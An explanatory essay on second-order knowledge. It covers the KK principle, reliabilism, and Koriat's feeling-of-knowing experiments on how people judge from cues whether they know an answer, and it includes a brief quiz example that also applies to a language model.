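# Can reliable inference from one's own cues amount to knowing that one knows?

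## What it is to know that one knows

Second-order knowledge is knowledge that one knows something. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has first-order knowledge about Australia. If she also knows that she knows this, she has second-order knowledge, which is about herself. Philosophers write first-order knowledge as "S knows that p", where S is the subject and p is any claim, and second-order knowledge as "S knows that S knows that p".

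Knowing that one knows is useful whenever somebody has to decide whether to rely on memory. A traveller wonders whether to look up the platform number again, and a student wonders whether she can skip a chapter. People in this position mostly go by cues. The answer came at once, or the name looks familiar, or the question belongs to a field they once studied. A cue is anything available to a subject that bears on whether it knows the answer. Suppose reliable cues lead the student to think, correctly, "I know this." Is that thought itself knowledge? If it is, people can find out what they know in roughly the same way they find out what somebody else knows.

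### The parts of the claim

Asking whether someone knows that she knows requires some account of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last substantively revised in January 2026) begins with three conditions. First, the claim must be true. If the home team came back and won, spectators did not know that it would lose, even if it is natural to say they "knew" it. Second, the subject must believe the claim outright, which means she has settled the question and does not merely think the claim fairly likely. Third, something besides its truth must count in the belief's favor, because a belief can be true by luck. If a man flips a coin, becomes convinced for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, he still did not know that it would.

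The hard part is saying what the "something more" is. It is usually called justification, which most writers understand as support from the subject's evidence, while reliabilists focus on how reliable the process behind the belief is. But a justified belief can still be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an example in about 770. Travellers on a hot day think they see water and walk towards it. They find that it was a mirage, but there happens to be water under a rock at that very spot. They had good reason to believe that there was water there, and they were right, but it seems wrong to say that they knew. No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, so it is best to leave the third condition open and say that S knows that p when p is true, S believes that p, and her belief meets whatever else knowledge requires.

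These three parts reappear inside second-order knowledge. Segal, in *Knowing That One Knows*, sets out a version by the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, who worked with the older definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Write K for "she knows that", B for "she believes that" and E for "she has adequate evidence that". Then:

Kp = Bp and Ep and p

KKp = K(Bp and Ep and p) = KBp and KEp and Kp

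The second line relies on the assumption that knowing several things together means knowing each of them. Its last term, Kp, is the first-order knowledge she already has. She must also know that she believes that p (KBp) and that her evidence is adequate (KEp).

Hilpinen thought that people can fail at the second of these, since someone may have good evidence without appreciating how good it is. Segal argues that they can also fail at the first. His example is a man whose wife is dogmatic about politics. The man happily argues about politics with other people but never raises it with her, which makes sense only if he believes that she is closed-minded. Yet he sincerely denies it, both to himself and to his friends. A reliabilist would change only the last item on the list. In *The KK Principle*, Eagle takes knowing that I know that p to involve knowing that I believe p and knowing that my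 belief rests on a reliable process.

Knowing that one knows can sound more demanding than it should. A ten-year-old who says she knows her own address is surely right, and most people would add that she knows that she knows it, though she has never asked herself whether her evidence is adequate or her memory reliable. An analysis of knowledge is safest read as a list of what must be the case for "I know" to be true. Theories disagree about how much of that list a subject must establish for herself before her judgment that she knows counts as knowledge.

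### Why a correct answer is not enough

A self-prediction is a subject's judgement of whether its own answer is or will be correct. It is much easier to test than a claim to know, because the tester needs only an answer key, but it concerns only the first item on the list. A candidate might have no idea which of two options is right, pick one, feel a surge of confidence, and correctly announce that she has got it right. Her self-prediction would be true, but if she had said "I know this" she would have spoken falsely, for the same reason as the man with the coin.

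Conversely, a candidate can answer correctly and think that he does not know. Colin Radford published the standard example in 1966, and Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he knows no English history, but his friend Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. When Tom tells him so, Jean supposes that he may have picked it up on a Shakespeare course.

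Five out of ten is a poor mark, but nobody gets five such answers right by chance. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) quote Radford's verdict from one of his later papers: "He remembers, so he knows." Radford also held that Jean does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. Jean would then have knowledge without belief, which would remove the second item from the list.

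Most philosophers resisted, but for a long time they had little evidence beyond their own sense of what one would say about Jean. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, then tried a modified version of the story on passers-by on a university campus. In their version, Kate has carefully studied the date of Elizabeth's death, panics when the teacher announces that one minute remains, and writes "1603", which she takes to be a guess. Each person answered one question about Kate, with thirty people per question. In the first group, 87% said she knew the date; in the second, 37% said she believed it; and in the third, 77% said she "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603. The researchers suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess".

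Rose and Schaffer reply that "belief" can mean either conscious endorsement or stored information. Kate does not consciously endorse the date, but it is in her memory and guides what she writes. Her panic only blocks her access to it, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the question to ask about stored belief, people's answers again fit the view that knowledge requires belief. Ambardekar instead questions whether Jean knows the answer at all. If Jean has good grounds for doubting his answer, those grounds count against his knowing it. If he has none, his doubt is irrational and may be a sign that something is wrong with the faculties his knowledge would depend on.

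The surveys are weak evidence here, because they record how people use words, and swapping "believe" for "think" changed the result by forty points. It still seems safe to say that, on all of these accounts, the examinee does not know that he knows the answer when he gives it, because he thinks he is guessing. A bystander who predicted that Jean would get the question right would have been correct, and the philosophers could all have agreed with that prediction while still disagreeing about whether Jean knew the answer. Jean eventually concludes from his score that he did know some English history, but Tom has the same evidence.

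The sense of "know" at issue here requires more than true belief, though in everyday talk a right answer is often enough. If a teacher asks how many of her students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, she may simply want the number who would say "Vienna". Some epistemologists accept a lightweight sense of "know" on which true belief suffices. In that sense, a person who correctly predicts that an answer she believes is right has also correctly predicted that she knows it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most of those who accept the lightweight sense think there is also a stronger one, and that theories of knowledge are mainly about the stronger one.

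### The KK principle

The best-known debate about second-order knowledge is over the KK principle, which concerns a related question that is easily confused with this one. In its simplest form, the principle is that whoever knows that p also knows that she knows it (Kp → KKp). Jaakko Hintikka, whose work made the principle a central topic, credited it to Plato, Aristotle, Augustine, Averroës, Aquinas, Spinoza, Schopenhauer and Prichard. Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* reproduces his list and adds that Bernard Williams found the principle in Descartes.

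The modern discussion began in logic. In 1951 G. H. von Wright proposed that the logic of "knows" is a branch of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and Hintikka developed the idea in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that, in the resulting system, a person knows that p when p is true in every possible world (every way things might be) compatible with what she knows. Modal logicians already had a question about whether necessary truths are necessarily necessary, and KK is its counterpart for knowledge. Suppose world v is compatible with what she actually knows, and world u is compatible with what she would know if she were in v. For KK to hold in every case, u must also be compatible with what she actually knows.

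The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs Hintikka's argument that someone who knows p can know that she knows it. The argument assumes that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once someone has it, no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p. If her evidence left open the possibility that she does not know p, further inquiry could reveal that she does not know it. That discovery would give her a reason to stop believing p, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out her not knowing p, and whoever has it can know that she knows.

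The argument looks sound if one grants its starting point, but Hintikka made clear in 1970 that it describes a very strong, idealised concept of knowledge. By that standard, a person answering quiz questions from memory would know almost nothing. Hintikka thought that philosophers and scientists would do better without this concept, because the evidence it requires would end discussion.

Later defenders have mostly preferred a weaker principle, on which someone who knows that p is in a position to know that she knows it. Das and Salow point out that a person may know something without ever having formed a belief about whether she knows it. Even the weaker principle needs exceptions, for instance for subjects who lack the concept of knowledge. It is appealing because denying it seems to make some very odd remarks acceptable, such as "It's raining, but I take no view on whether I know that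 it is."

The most discussed argument against KK is Timothy Williamson's, from 2000. A woman is freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and is hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to how cold she feels, but she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson relies on a condition that philosophers call safety, which says that someone knows a thing only if her belief could not easily have been false. If she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she must still feel cold at the next, because otherwise her belief would have come too close to being false. If she is also in a position to know that she feels cold whenever she does, then feeling cold at one millisecond guarantees feeling cold at the next, and so on until noon. Since she is hot by noon, she must at some point feel cold without being in a position to know it. People also gain and lose knowledge gradually,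 so Williamson concludes that someone can likewise know something without being in a position to know that she knows it, which means that KK fails. Critics have mostly challenged the safety condition.

Even if Williamson is right, his argument produces a failure of KK somewhere near the borderline and does not affect the woman's knowledge at dawn that she is freezing. Someone who rejects KK can still hold that people very often know that they know. Accepting KK would not settle much about cues either, because the principle implies that second-order knowledge is within reach but does not explain how anyone reaches it. Das and Salow complain that the debate has generally ignored how people reach it. They add that if people discovered what they know by inference from their own behaviour, it would be surprising for the answer always to be available. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt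 that cues could ever vindicate KK, but it leaves open whether cues can sometimes supply second-order knowledge.

### A hundred answers

A numerical example helps to keep these questions apart. Suppose a quiz contestant answers 100 questions from memory and believes every answer she gives, so Radford's puzzle does not arise. She gets 85 right. She knows 80 of those answers, and the other 5 are correct by luck. For example, she might misremember a rhyme for remembering rivers, but still get the right river from the garbled version.

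After each answer she also says whether she knows it, judging by cues such as the topic, how quickly the answer came and how familiar it feels. She says "I know" of 76 answers, and she does know 72 of them. A friend in the audience has the same cues, because he hears the topics, can time her replies and has heard from her how familiar each answer feels. He says "she knows" of the same 76 answers, so he too is right 72 times.

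| | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Believed by the contestant | 100 |
| Correct | 85 |
| Correct and known | 80 |
| Correct by luck | 5 |
| She says "I know" | 76 |
| She says "I know" and does know | 72 |

The reliability of a way of forming judgements is the proportion of its judgements that are true. For her "I know" verdicts on this quiz, it is 72 out of 76, or about 95%. If she had ignored the cues and said "I know" every time, she would have been right in 80 cases out of 100, so the cues make her verdicts more reliable. But they also lead her to pass over 8 answers that she does know. KK implies that she is in a position to know that she knows each of the 80 known answers, including those 8. The question about cues is whether any of the 72 true verdicts amounts to knowledge.

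The same figures show how much a test of self-prediction can differ from a test of second-order knowledge. Her four false verdicts might have fallen on lucky answers, wrong answers or a mixture. If all four fell on lucky answers, then all 76 answers she vouched for were correct, and a marker with an answer key would give her a perfect score for self-prediction. If all four fell on wrong answers, the marker would find 72 of the 76 correct. Her record at recognising her own knowledge is the same in both cases. The marker can't detect this from the answer key, which shows that 85 of her answers were correct but not that she knew 80 of them.

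People can also express a self-prediction as a number. A subject is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its rate of success, so that about 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% are correct, and likewise for every other level. Calibration is desirable, but it can be easy to achieve. If the contestant knows from experience that she usually gets 85 out of 100, she can put 85% on every answer and be perfectly calibrated with no idea which answers are wrong. Another contestant might put 60% on each of her correct answers and 40% on each of her mistakes. She would be badly calibrated, even though her confidence would perfectly distinguish her correct answers from her mistakes.

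The same case can be described with a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. The model answers 100 questions and attaches "I know" to 76 of its answers, correctly in 72 cases, just as the contestant did. A second model with access to the same cues, such as the topic and wording of the question, attaches the same labels to the same answers. Counting 80 of the answers as knowledge assumes that a language model can believe and know things. Many people would dispute that, but the assumption lets the same question arise for the model and the original contestant.

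Reliabilists hold that a true verdict is knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, usually with some further condition to exclude luck. On this view, either contestant could know that it knows from cues that anyone else might use. Opponents of reliabilism hold that knowing one's own knowledge takes a first-person method, which a person can use only on their own mind. Without such a method, they hold, the contestant knows no more about herself than her friend does.

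## How people judge from cues whether they know something

The quiz contestant was judging answers she had already given. Psychologists first studied people who can't produce an answer but still feel sure they know it. Someone might be unable to name the author of a novel, for example, but be confident of picking the right name from a list. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. It is strongest in the tip-of-the-tongue state, when the missing word seems about to come to mind.

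J. T. Hart introduced the usual way of measuring the feeling of knowing in 1965. The experimenter asks a question, such as the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the subject can't recall the answer, she judges how likely she is to recognise it. Later she tries to pick it out from among wrong answers. People generally do better on the questions they felt they knew, which suggests that the feeling carries some information. The psychologist Asher Koriat sums up the standard finding in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993) as accuracy above chance but far from perfect.

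The subject is predicting something about themselves, and this prediction may also be right by luck. Someone who guesses among eight options will be right one time in eight.

### A monitor or an inference

Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't recall it. Psychologists call this the trace-access account, a trace being what an experience leaves in memory. Koriat compares the monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they had never learned. It would readily explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate, but not why it is sometimes wrong.

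On the rival accounts, people infer from cues that the answer is in memory, rather than consulting a directory. They do this much as they might predict anything else, though often without noticing it. In 1987 Lynne Reder proposed that the cue is the familiarity of the question. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) describe her experiments in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*. People judged how common various words were, and some of those words then appeared in general knowledge questions. Having just seen the words made people more likely to say that they knew the answers, with no matching improvement in their recall or recognition.

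Reder and Ritter found something similar with arithmetic in 1992. After people had seen 25 + 39 several times, they were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 + 46, a new problem. It is hard to see why a familiar-looking question would affect a monitor that detects stored answers. Schwartz and Metcalfe also showed people the answer beforehand, which should strengthen their memory of it, but this generally had no effect on their feeling of knowing.

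### From fragments to a feeling

In Koriat's accessibility model, the feeling of knowing comes from trying to answer the question, whereas familiarity can come from just a glance at it. Suppose someone is trying to recall a name. As she searches, other things come to mind, such as a first letter, a similar-sounding name or the occasion when she heard it. Even if the name itself doesn't come, the more of these fragments she recalls, and the more quickly and vividly they come, the more strongly she feels that she knows it. If nothing comes, she feels that she doesn't. The feeling also affects the search, because people search longer when they think there is something to find.

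According to the model, she has no direct way of telling which fragments are right, so a wrong first letter can strengthen her feeling that she knows the answer, just as a right one can. She may even feel that she knows the capital of Sweden because she can recall the capital of Denmark.

Koriat complains that the usual experiments could not test this, because their design presupposed that people can tell whether their answers are correct. Experimenters asked about the feeling of knowing only after a subject failed to give the correct answer. A subject who correctly said "Andorra" went straight to the next question, while one who wrongly said "Liechtenstein" had to rate her chances of recognising the answer. But the two cases may look alike to the subject, since in both she has come up with an answer.

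In a 1973 experiment by Blake, people memorised three letters and then had to report three, guessing if necessary. When none of their letters was correct, they said 32% of the time that they would recognise the full set. When two were correct, they said so 73% of the time. Using the number of correct letters to explain this feeling of knowing assumes that people can somehow tell their correct letters from their guesses, which is a large part of what needed explaining.

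### Counting letters

Koriat let people decide how much to report, so that he could separate how much they remembered from how accurately they remembered it. In his first experiment, thirty students saw forty strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of a distracting task, they reported as many letters as they could remember. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong one forfeited all the points for that string, which discouraged wild guessing. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out of eight. Koriat collected ratings on every trial, even when the student had recalled the whole string.

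| Letters reported | Mean rating | Recognition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

Students who reported more letters felt surer, even when the extra letters were wrong. Koriat compared trials with equal numbers of correct letters, and ratings were higher for the trials with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons. Recognition was lower for those trials in 15 of 19 comparisons. Two students each reported four letters that were all wrong, and their ratings averaged 90. Both had recalled the previous string exactly, in the right order.

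Correct letters did raise ratings slightly more than wrong ones. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that correct letters come to mind faster and people respond to the speed, though someone who believes in the monitor could cite the difference as evidence for it.

He tested this in a second experiment, in which 24 students memorised strings of five letters and he timed how long they took to begin their reports. Fully correct reports did start sooner than partly wrong ones of the same length. Faster reports also got higher ratings, 43.1 against 38.8 with length held constant. The gap is small, and timing reports can't establish that speed caused the feeling, but the results show how people could be sensitive to accuracy without direct access to it.

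In the third experiment, the fragments were bits of meaning. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations of 48 invented "Somali" words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or bad, or they could abstain. When they answered, they were right 67% of the time. Their ratings averaged 50.1 when the answer was right, 47.3 when it was wrong and only 34.9 when they abstained, so a mistaken impression raised the feeling nearly as much as a correct one. But this time the feeling hardly predicted recognition. Students recognised 60.6% of the items they had rated high and 57.3% of those they had rated low. The experiment therefore supports Koriat's view of what produces the feeling but can't help explain its accuracy.

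### Why the feeling is usually right

If wrong fragments also strengthen the feeling of knowing, its accuracy needs another explanation. Koriat's is that what comes to mind is usually correct. In the first experiment, 88.8% of the letters people reported were correct. Someone who judges by how much she remembers will therefore mostly be judging by how much she remembers correctly.

The figures from that experiment show how well this works. Let C be the number of correct letters a student reports on a trial, W the number of wrong ones and T the total, so that T = C + W. The variance of each number measures how much it changes from trial to trial. On average it was 1.08 for C and 0.33 for W. The two were also negatively correlated (−0.51), because students who remembered a string well reported more correct letters and fewer wrong ones. That correlation gives a covariance, a measure of how far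 two numbers rise and fall together, of about −0.30. Then:

cov(T, C) = var(C) + cov(C, W) ≈ 1.08 − 0.30 = 0.78

cov(T, W) = var(W) + cov(C, W) ≈ 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03

These are averages over students, so the sums are only approximate, but they fit the correlations Koriat reports. The total correlated at .83 with the number of correct letters and at .00 with the number of wrong ones. A student who can't tell right letters from wrong can still use the total, because it rises and falls almost entirely with the number of right ones.

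Koriat then asked whether the students' feelings contained any information that the letter count did not. He used a statistic called gamma, which is calculated from the pairs of strings where a student recognised one, missed the other and rated the two differently. Gamma is the proportion of these pairs in which the recognised string had the higher rating, minus the proportion in which it had the lower. It is 1 if the recognised string always had the higher rating, 0 if it did half the time, which is no better than chance, and −1 if it never did.

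After Koriat sorted the ratings into high and low, gamma averaged .55, which corresponds to correct predictions in about 78% of pairs. He could also calculate gamma for the letter count in 27 of the 30 students. For them, it was .58 for the letter count and .51 for their own feelings. In the second experiment, the values were .56 and .47. Someone who knew the letter counts could therefore have predicted the students' recognition about as well as the students did.

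That result doesn't rule out a monitor, since its readings might happen to agree with the letter count, but a monitor isn't needed to explain the results of these experiments. Strings of consonants are very different from ordinary knowledge, though, and Koriat chose them partly because they provide so few other cues.

### Questions that mislead

If the feeling is accurate only because memory is, it should fail where memory misleads. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with 95 general knowledge questions. Thirty-six students tried to answer each one, rated their chance of recognising the answer and later chose among four options. Koriat gave every question two scores:

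accessibility = students who gave any answer ÷ students asked

accuracy = students who gave the correct answer ÷ students who gave any answer

For instance, fourteen students gave an answer when asked to name the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so that question scores 39% for accessibility and zero for accuracy. Only six gave an answer when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six said Zimmerman, so that question scores 17% for accessibility and 100% for accuracy.

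Koriat had deliberately included many deceptive questions, which prompt more wrong answers than right ones. In the end, 37 questions were deceptive, 52 prompted mostly right answers, and six were evenly split. The feeling predicted recognition well on the mostly-right questions, with a gamma of .69, but on the deceptive questions gamma was −.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. When students felt surest about a deceptive question, they put their chances of choosing correctly at 94% on average, but they did so only 30.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

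Koriat repeated the analysis using only the cases in which a student had given no answer, to check whether these students were simply confident in wrong answers they had already written down. The contrast remained, with gammas of .50 and −.05. This restriction also meant that he was no longer classifying questions by the same answers whose ratings he was testing.

Koriat's second experiment measured the feeling earlier, with a technique similar to Reder's "game-show" method, in which people quickly say whether they know an answer before they try to find it. Thirty new students had five seconds to rate each question and were told not to search for the answer. The recognition test now offered two options, so guessing would give 50%. Koriat matched 37 mostly-right questions with the 37 deceptive ones for accessibility, and added 36 that hardly anyone could answer at all. The figures below again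 leave out the cases in which an answer came to mind.

| Answers the question usually prompts | Mean rating (%) | Recognition rate (%) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76.1 | 73.3 | .31 |
| Mostly wrong | 76.4 | 43.9 | −.18 |
| Hardly any | 58.7 | 45.1 | .02 |

Students' feelings were equally strong for the first two kinds of question, although recognition differed by nearly thirty points. Recognition was about the same for the last two kinds, but the feelings were very different. On the deceptive questions, students reliably did worse the surer they were.

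The trace-access account can perhaps be extended to cover confident mistakes. If someone firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, her memory contains something for a monitor to detect. But the account posits a monitor to indicate whether she knows the answer, and a monitor that responded as readily to stored mistakes as to stored facts could not do that.

Koriat still had to show that such questions bring fragments to mind when no answer comes. In a third experiment, he gave 18 students thirty seconds per question and asked them, when they couldn't answer, to write down whatever they could about the answer, such as letters or the number of syllables. They wrote about 0.38 fragments per question for both the mostly-right and the deceptive questions, and 0.17 for the questions that hardly anyone could answer. The fragments were more often correct for the mostly-right questions.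 The model predicts this pattern, but the numbers are small, and students gave higher ratings to the more accessible questions even when they had written nothing down. Either they had fragments in mind that they couldn't write down, or something else was contributing to the feeling.

Koriat chose the deceptive questions to break the usual link between feeling that one knows something and actually knowing it. Their number in his test therefore doesn't show how often people meet such questions, which matters when judging how reliable the feeling is.

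### Where familiarity comes in

Familiarity may be that something else. Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined Reder's account with Koriat's after noticing that people responded differently to two similar questions. When a group of Israeli students was asked which US state is home to Yale University, 42% gave an answer, all of them wrong, and they named nine different states. Another group was asked the same about the College of William and Mary. They gave no answers and rightly felt that they didn't know. Both groups could have gone through the same list of states, but it seems only the familiar name led anyone to try.

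On the combined model, a question's familiarity produces an early feeling of knowing and determines whether the person searches her memory for the answer. If she does, the fragments she finds strengthen the feeling further. If the question looks unfamiliar, she hardly searches, so the number of possible answers she might have found has little effect on the feeling.

To test this, the researchers wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked for the composer and the choreographer of "Swan Lake" and of a much less familiar ballet, "The Legend of Joseph". People can think of many more composers than choreographers. Across all the sets, people in a separate group listed about seven members of a larger category in forty seconds and two members of a smaller one.

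Forty students then rated their chances of recognising the answers. Ratings averaged 49% for questions about familiar things and 33% for questions about unfamiliar ones. They were also higher for large categories than for small ones, 45% against 38%, and nearly all of that difference came from the familiar questions. The higher ratings for large categories make sense if people are responding to how much comes to mind, even though having more composers to choose from ought to make it harder to pick the right one.

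Differences in knowledge can't easily explain why questions with large categories got higher ratings when the subject was familiar but hardly any higher when it was unfamiliar. In the separate group, people answered 10.6% of the large-category questions correctly when the subject was familiar, against 5.4% of the small-category ones. The gap was wider for unfamiliar subjects, at 10.8% against 2.6%. In later experiments, the same pattern of ratings appeared when students gave them after a delay but not when they gave them at once, as one would expect if familiarity acts first and the search takes time.

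### Feeling that one knows and working it out

People sometimes infer what they know by reasoning it out. Few people asked how old Dwight Eisenhower was when he died will feel that the number is somewhere in their memory. But someone who has read a biography of him may think that she ought to know it, or that she could pick the right age from a list. Koriat suggests that this is better called a judgement of knowing, since it works in the same way as a prediction about anything else.

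The feeling of knowing usually arises without deliberate reasoning. When three letters of the string come to mind, the student feels that she knows it, without telling herself that three letters are a lot and that she will therefore probably recognise the string. She may be barely conscious of the process that turns the cues into a feeling. Koriat and Levy-Sadot call such judgements experience-based, as opposed to information-based judgements, which rest on deliberate reasoning from beliefs and memories.

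The deceptive questions provide some evidence that the early feeling doesn't come from weighing the clues. Some of them had prompted no more than three different wrong answers in the first group of students, while others had prompted four or more. A person who was weighing the evidence should be less confident when it supports several answers. But in the five-second experiment, Koriat found average ratings of 77.5% for the first kind and 78.4% for the second. His comparison assumes that a question that draws many different answers from a group also suggests several answers to each member, which may not always be true.

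People can also move from feeling to reasoning during a single search. Someone may notice that a name seems familiar only because she saw it in that morning's newspaper, and so discount the feeling. Koriat expects such reasoning to matter more as the search goes on, and more with real-world knowledge than with strings of letters, where there is little to reason about.

Peter Carruthers, who holds that people know their own attitudes by interpreting sensory evidence, draws on this research. Both kinds of judgement count as inference in the psychologists' sense, but the reader of the Eisenhower biography can say why she thinks she would know his age. The student with three letters may be just as likely to be right, but if asked how she knows that she knows the string, she may only be able to say that it feels that way.

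## The argument that a reliable route is enough

A student who can only say that it feels as if she knows the string gives others little reason to believe her, but reliabilists think she may still know that she knows it, provided such feelings are usually right. Goldman (1979) gave this view its classic form in *What is Justified Belief?* He observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to false beliefs, while good ways, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified when a reliable process caused it.

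Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman didn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, but he didn't require perfection, so he accepted that some justified beliefs are false.

Goldman's theory concerns justification, which he thought knowledge requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest version for knowledge, on which S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and a reliable process produced the belief. S needn't know anything about the process. Goldman's example is a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief and has since forgotten the evidence. He may be unable to defend the belief, but memory has preserved its justification.

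Goldman has a separate rule for processes that start from other beliefs. Even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if its premises are false, so he requires only that the premises be justified and that the reasoning usually lead to true conclusions when they are true. Both rules apply to judgements about what one knows. The student's feeling starts from letters coming to mind, and she needs no beliefs about them, so the process must usually produce true judgements. The reader of the Eisenhower biography starts from beliefs, such as that she has read the book and that readers tend to pick up facts like his age at death. If only vanity makes her think she read it, her conclusion is unjustified, however sensible her reasoning.

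### The argument in four steps

The reliabilist case for second-order knowledge from cues is short:

1. A true belief is knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it.
2. "I know that p" can be the content of a true belief.
3. Inference from cues can be a sufficiently reliable way of forming beliefs with that content.
4. So a true belief that I know that p, formed by inference from cues, can be knowledge.

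Premise 2 is hard to deny, at least for people. Premise 3 is partly a question for psychology. Koriat's results give it some support, though his students predicted whether they would recognise an answer, which is not quite the same as judging that they knew it. The main philosophical dispute is over premise 1.

The quiz contestant said "I know" 76 times and was right 72 times, or about 95% of the time. By this argument, if 95% is reliable enough and none of the 72 true verdicts was true by luck, then all 72 are second-order knowledge. Her four false verdicts came from the same process, so Goldman would call them justified, but they aren't knowledge because they are false.

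The argument has no premise about whose cues they are. The friend in the audience used the same cues to reach the same verdicts, so an argument of the same form shows that he can know that she knows. He believes "she knows" while she believes "I know", but this doesn't affect how reliable the process is.

Her belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia came from memory, while her belief that she knows this came from inference from cues. A man with a superb memory who judged his own knowledge by his mood would know a great deal but rarely know that he knows it. Another man might remember very little but be excellent at telling which things he remembers. Premise 3 is about the second man's ability to tell what he remembers.

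In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) argues similarly about justification. Someone believes that she is sitting in a chair, and also believes that this belief is justified. She might hold the second belief because she remembers that her senses have rarely misled her. If that is a reliable way of judging, the second belief is itself justified. This won't persuade a sceptic, since the believer can't prove that her senses are reliable, but reliabilists don't require such a proof.

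### Externalism and the KK principle

Reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that what makes a belief knowledge may lie outside the subject's awareness. Vision, for instance, would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, and people there might be unable to tell. Internalists hold that a subject can find out by introspection and reflection whether her belief has what knowledge requires beyond truth.

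Many externalists think that their view refutes the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. They argue that a person can know that p because a reliable process produced her belief, yet not know that she knows it, because she has no idea that the process is reliable. This argument would also be a serious problem for the view that cues can provide second-order knowledge. Most people have never considered how reliable their memories are, so the argument would deny them such knowledge however good their cues were.

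Okasha (2013), in *On a flawed argument against the KK principle*, quotes six authors who argue in this way, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on KK, and says that they all commit the same fallacy. Write K for "she knows that", B for "she believes that" and R for "a reliable process produced her belief that p". The argument then runs:

- She knows that p: Kp
- She doesn't know that her belief is reliable: not KR
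- Reliabilism says that Kp holds exactly when Bp and p and R all hold
- By the KK principle, KKp
- So K(Bp and p and R)
- So KR, which contradicts the second line

The mistake is in the fifth line, which substitutes the reliabilist's definition of knowledge into what the woman knows. People can know something under one description and not under another. A child can know that there is water in the glass without knowing that there is H2O in it, although water is H2O. Similarly, the woman can know that she knows that p without knowing that she has a true belief from a reliable process, because she may never have heard of reliabilism. Okasha's objection assumes that the reliabilist is describing what knowledge is, as a chemist describes water, and not what the word "know" means. He says that both sides usually understand reliabilism this way.

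Hilpinen's formula for second-order knowledge and Eagle's reliabilist version of it make the same substitution. Unless a person knows the correct definition of knowledge, these lists don't show what she has to know. The ten-year-old who knows that she knows her address doesn't need to know that definition.

A reliabilist may apply the definition to the first K in KKp. The woman then knows that she knows that p if she does know it, believes that she knows it, and formed that belief through a reliable process. The four-step argument uses these conditions. Okasha adds that second-order knowledge will be common if people's ways of judging what they know are mostly reliable, but otherwise it may not be.

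Okasha mentions a related mistake, which he thinks Williamson had in mind in a footnote. People sometimes argue that the woman can't know that her belief is reliable because she has no reason to think it is. But an externalist who accepts that people can know about the weather without such reasons has to accept that they can know about their own beliefs without them too. Okasha also finds the substitution fallacy on the other side of the debate, in a common argument that internalism supports KK. Even if the woman knows that she believes p, that p is true, and that she has good reasons, it doesn't follow that she knows that she knows p.

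Choosing a different subject can repair the argument against KK. Suppose reliabilism is true and an epistemologist knows it is. She knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but she doesn't know whether her memory for capitals is reliable. If she knew that she knew the capital, she could infer that a reliable process had produced her belief. So if she isn't in a position to know that a reliable process produced it, she doesn't know that she knows the capital, and KK fails. This version avoids the fallacy because she herself knows the reliabilist definition of knowledge.

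A defender of cues can accept this for some epistemologists, but he can also reverse the inference. If she can know from cues that she knows the capital, she can infer that her memory was reliable this time. That sounds suspiciously easy, and it resembles an objection about circular checking that reliabilists have to answer anyway.

### Greco's defence of KK

Daniel Greco argues that externalists can keep KK. As Beddor explains, Greco's theory relies on states that carry information. A state carries the information that p if conditions are normal and, whenever they are normal, a person is in that state only if p is true. Someone knows that p if she is in such a state and it causes or constitutes her belief that p.

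KK then follows fairly quickly. Let S be the state that carries the information that it is raining. In every normal situation where she is in S, it is raining and S carries that information. So, leaving aside whether she forms the relevant beliefs, she knows in all these situations that it is raining. S therefore also carries the information that she knows it. This assumes that what counts as normal doesn't vary from one normal situation to another.

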